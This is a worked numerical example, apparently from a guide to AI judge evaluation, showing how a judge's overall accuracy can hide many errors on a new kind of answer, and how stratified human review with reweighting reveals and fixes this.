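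### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, of which 950 are familiar and 50 use a new kind of solution. It is right on 96% of the familiar answers and 40% of the new ones. The team sends verdicts below 0.8 confidence to a person, which catches half of the errors on familiar answers but only 8 of the 30 on new ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Familiar | New kind | All |
|---|---|---|---|
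| Answers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Right verdicts before review | 912 (96%) | 20 (40%) | 932 (93.2%) |
| Sent to a person | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Verdicts accepted without review | 874 | 40 | 914 |
| Errors among the accepted verdicts | 19 (2%) | 22 (55%) | 41 (4.5%) |

The accepted verdicts are 95.5% right, so the judge meets a 95% target even though it is wrong on more than half of the new answers it decided alone. A random check of 100 accepted verdicts would probably not reveal this, because the sample would include only about four new answers, and roughly half of the four or five errors in the sample would be on familiar answers.

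If the team instead checks 70 familiar answers and 30 new ones, it should find one or two errors in the first group and about 16 in the second. The difference is then obvious at the same cost. To estimate overall accuracy from this sample, the team has to weight each group by its real share of the accepted verdicts:

overall accuracy = 0.956 × 0.978 + 0.044 × 0.45 = 0.955

Simply counting right verdicts in the sample would give about 82%, because the sample contains far more new answers than the full set does.

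Once the team knows about the problem, it can have people review all 50 new answers. This adds 40 reviews to the original 86 and removes 22 of the 41 remaining errors, so 97.8% of the accepted verdicts are right. Raising the confidence threshold instead would remove fewer errors per extra review, because most of those reviews would go to familiar answers that the judge had scored correctly.

The 50 answers can also affect the results more than their share suggests. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from ten models, 100 from each, and all 50 new ones are correct answers from one model. Before review, the judge's 30 errors lower that model's score by 30 percentage points. This could move the model from first place to last, even though the judge's overall agreement with people is still 93%.
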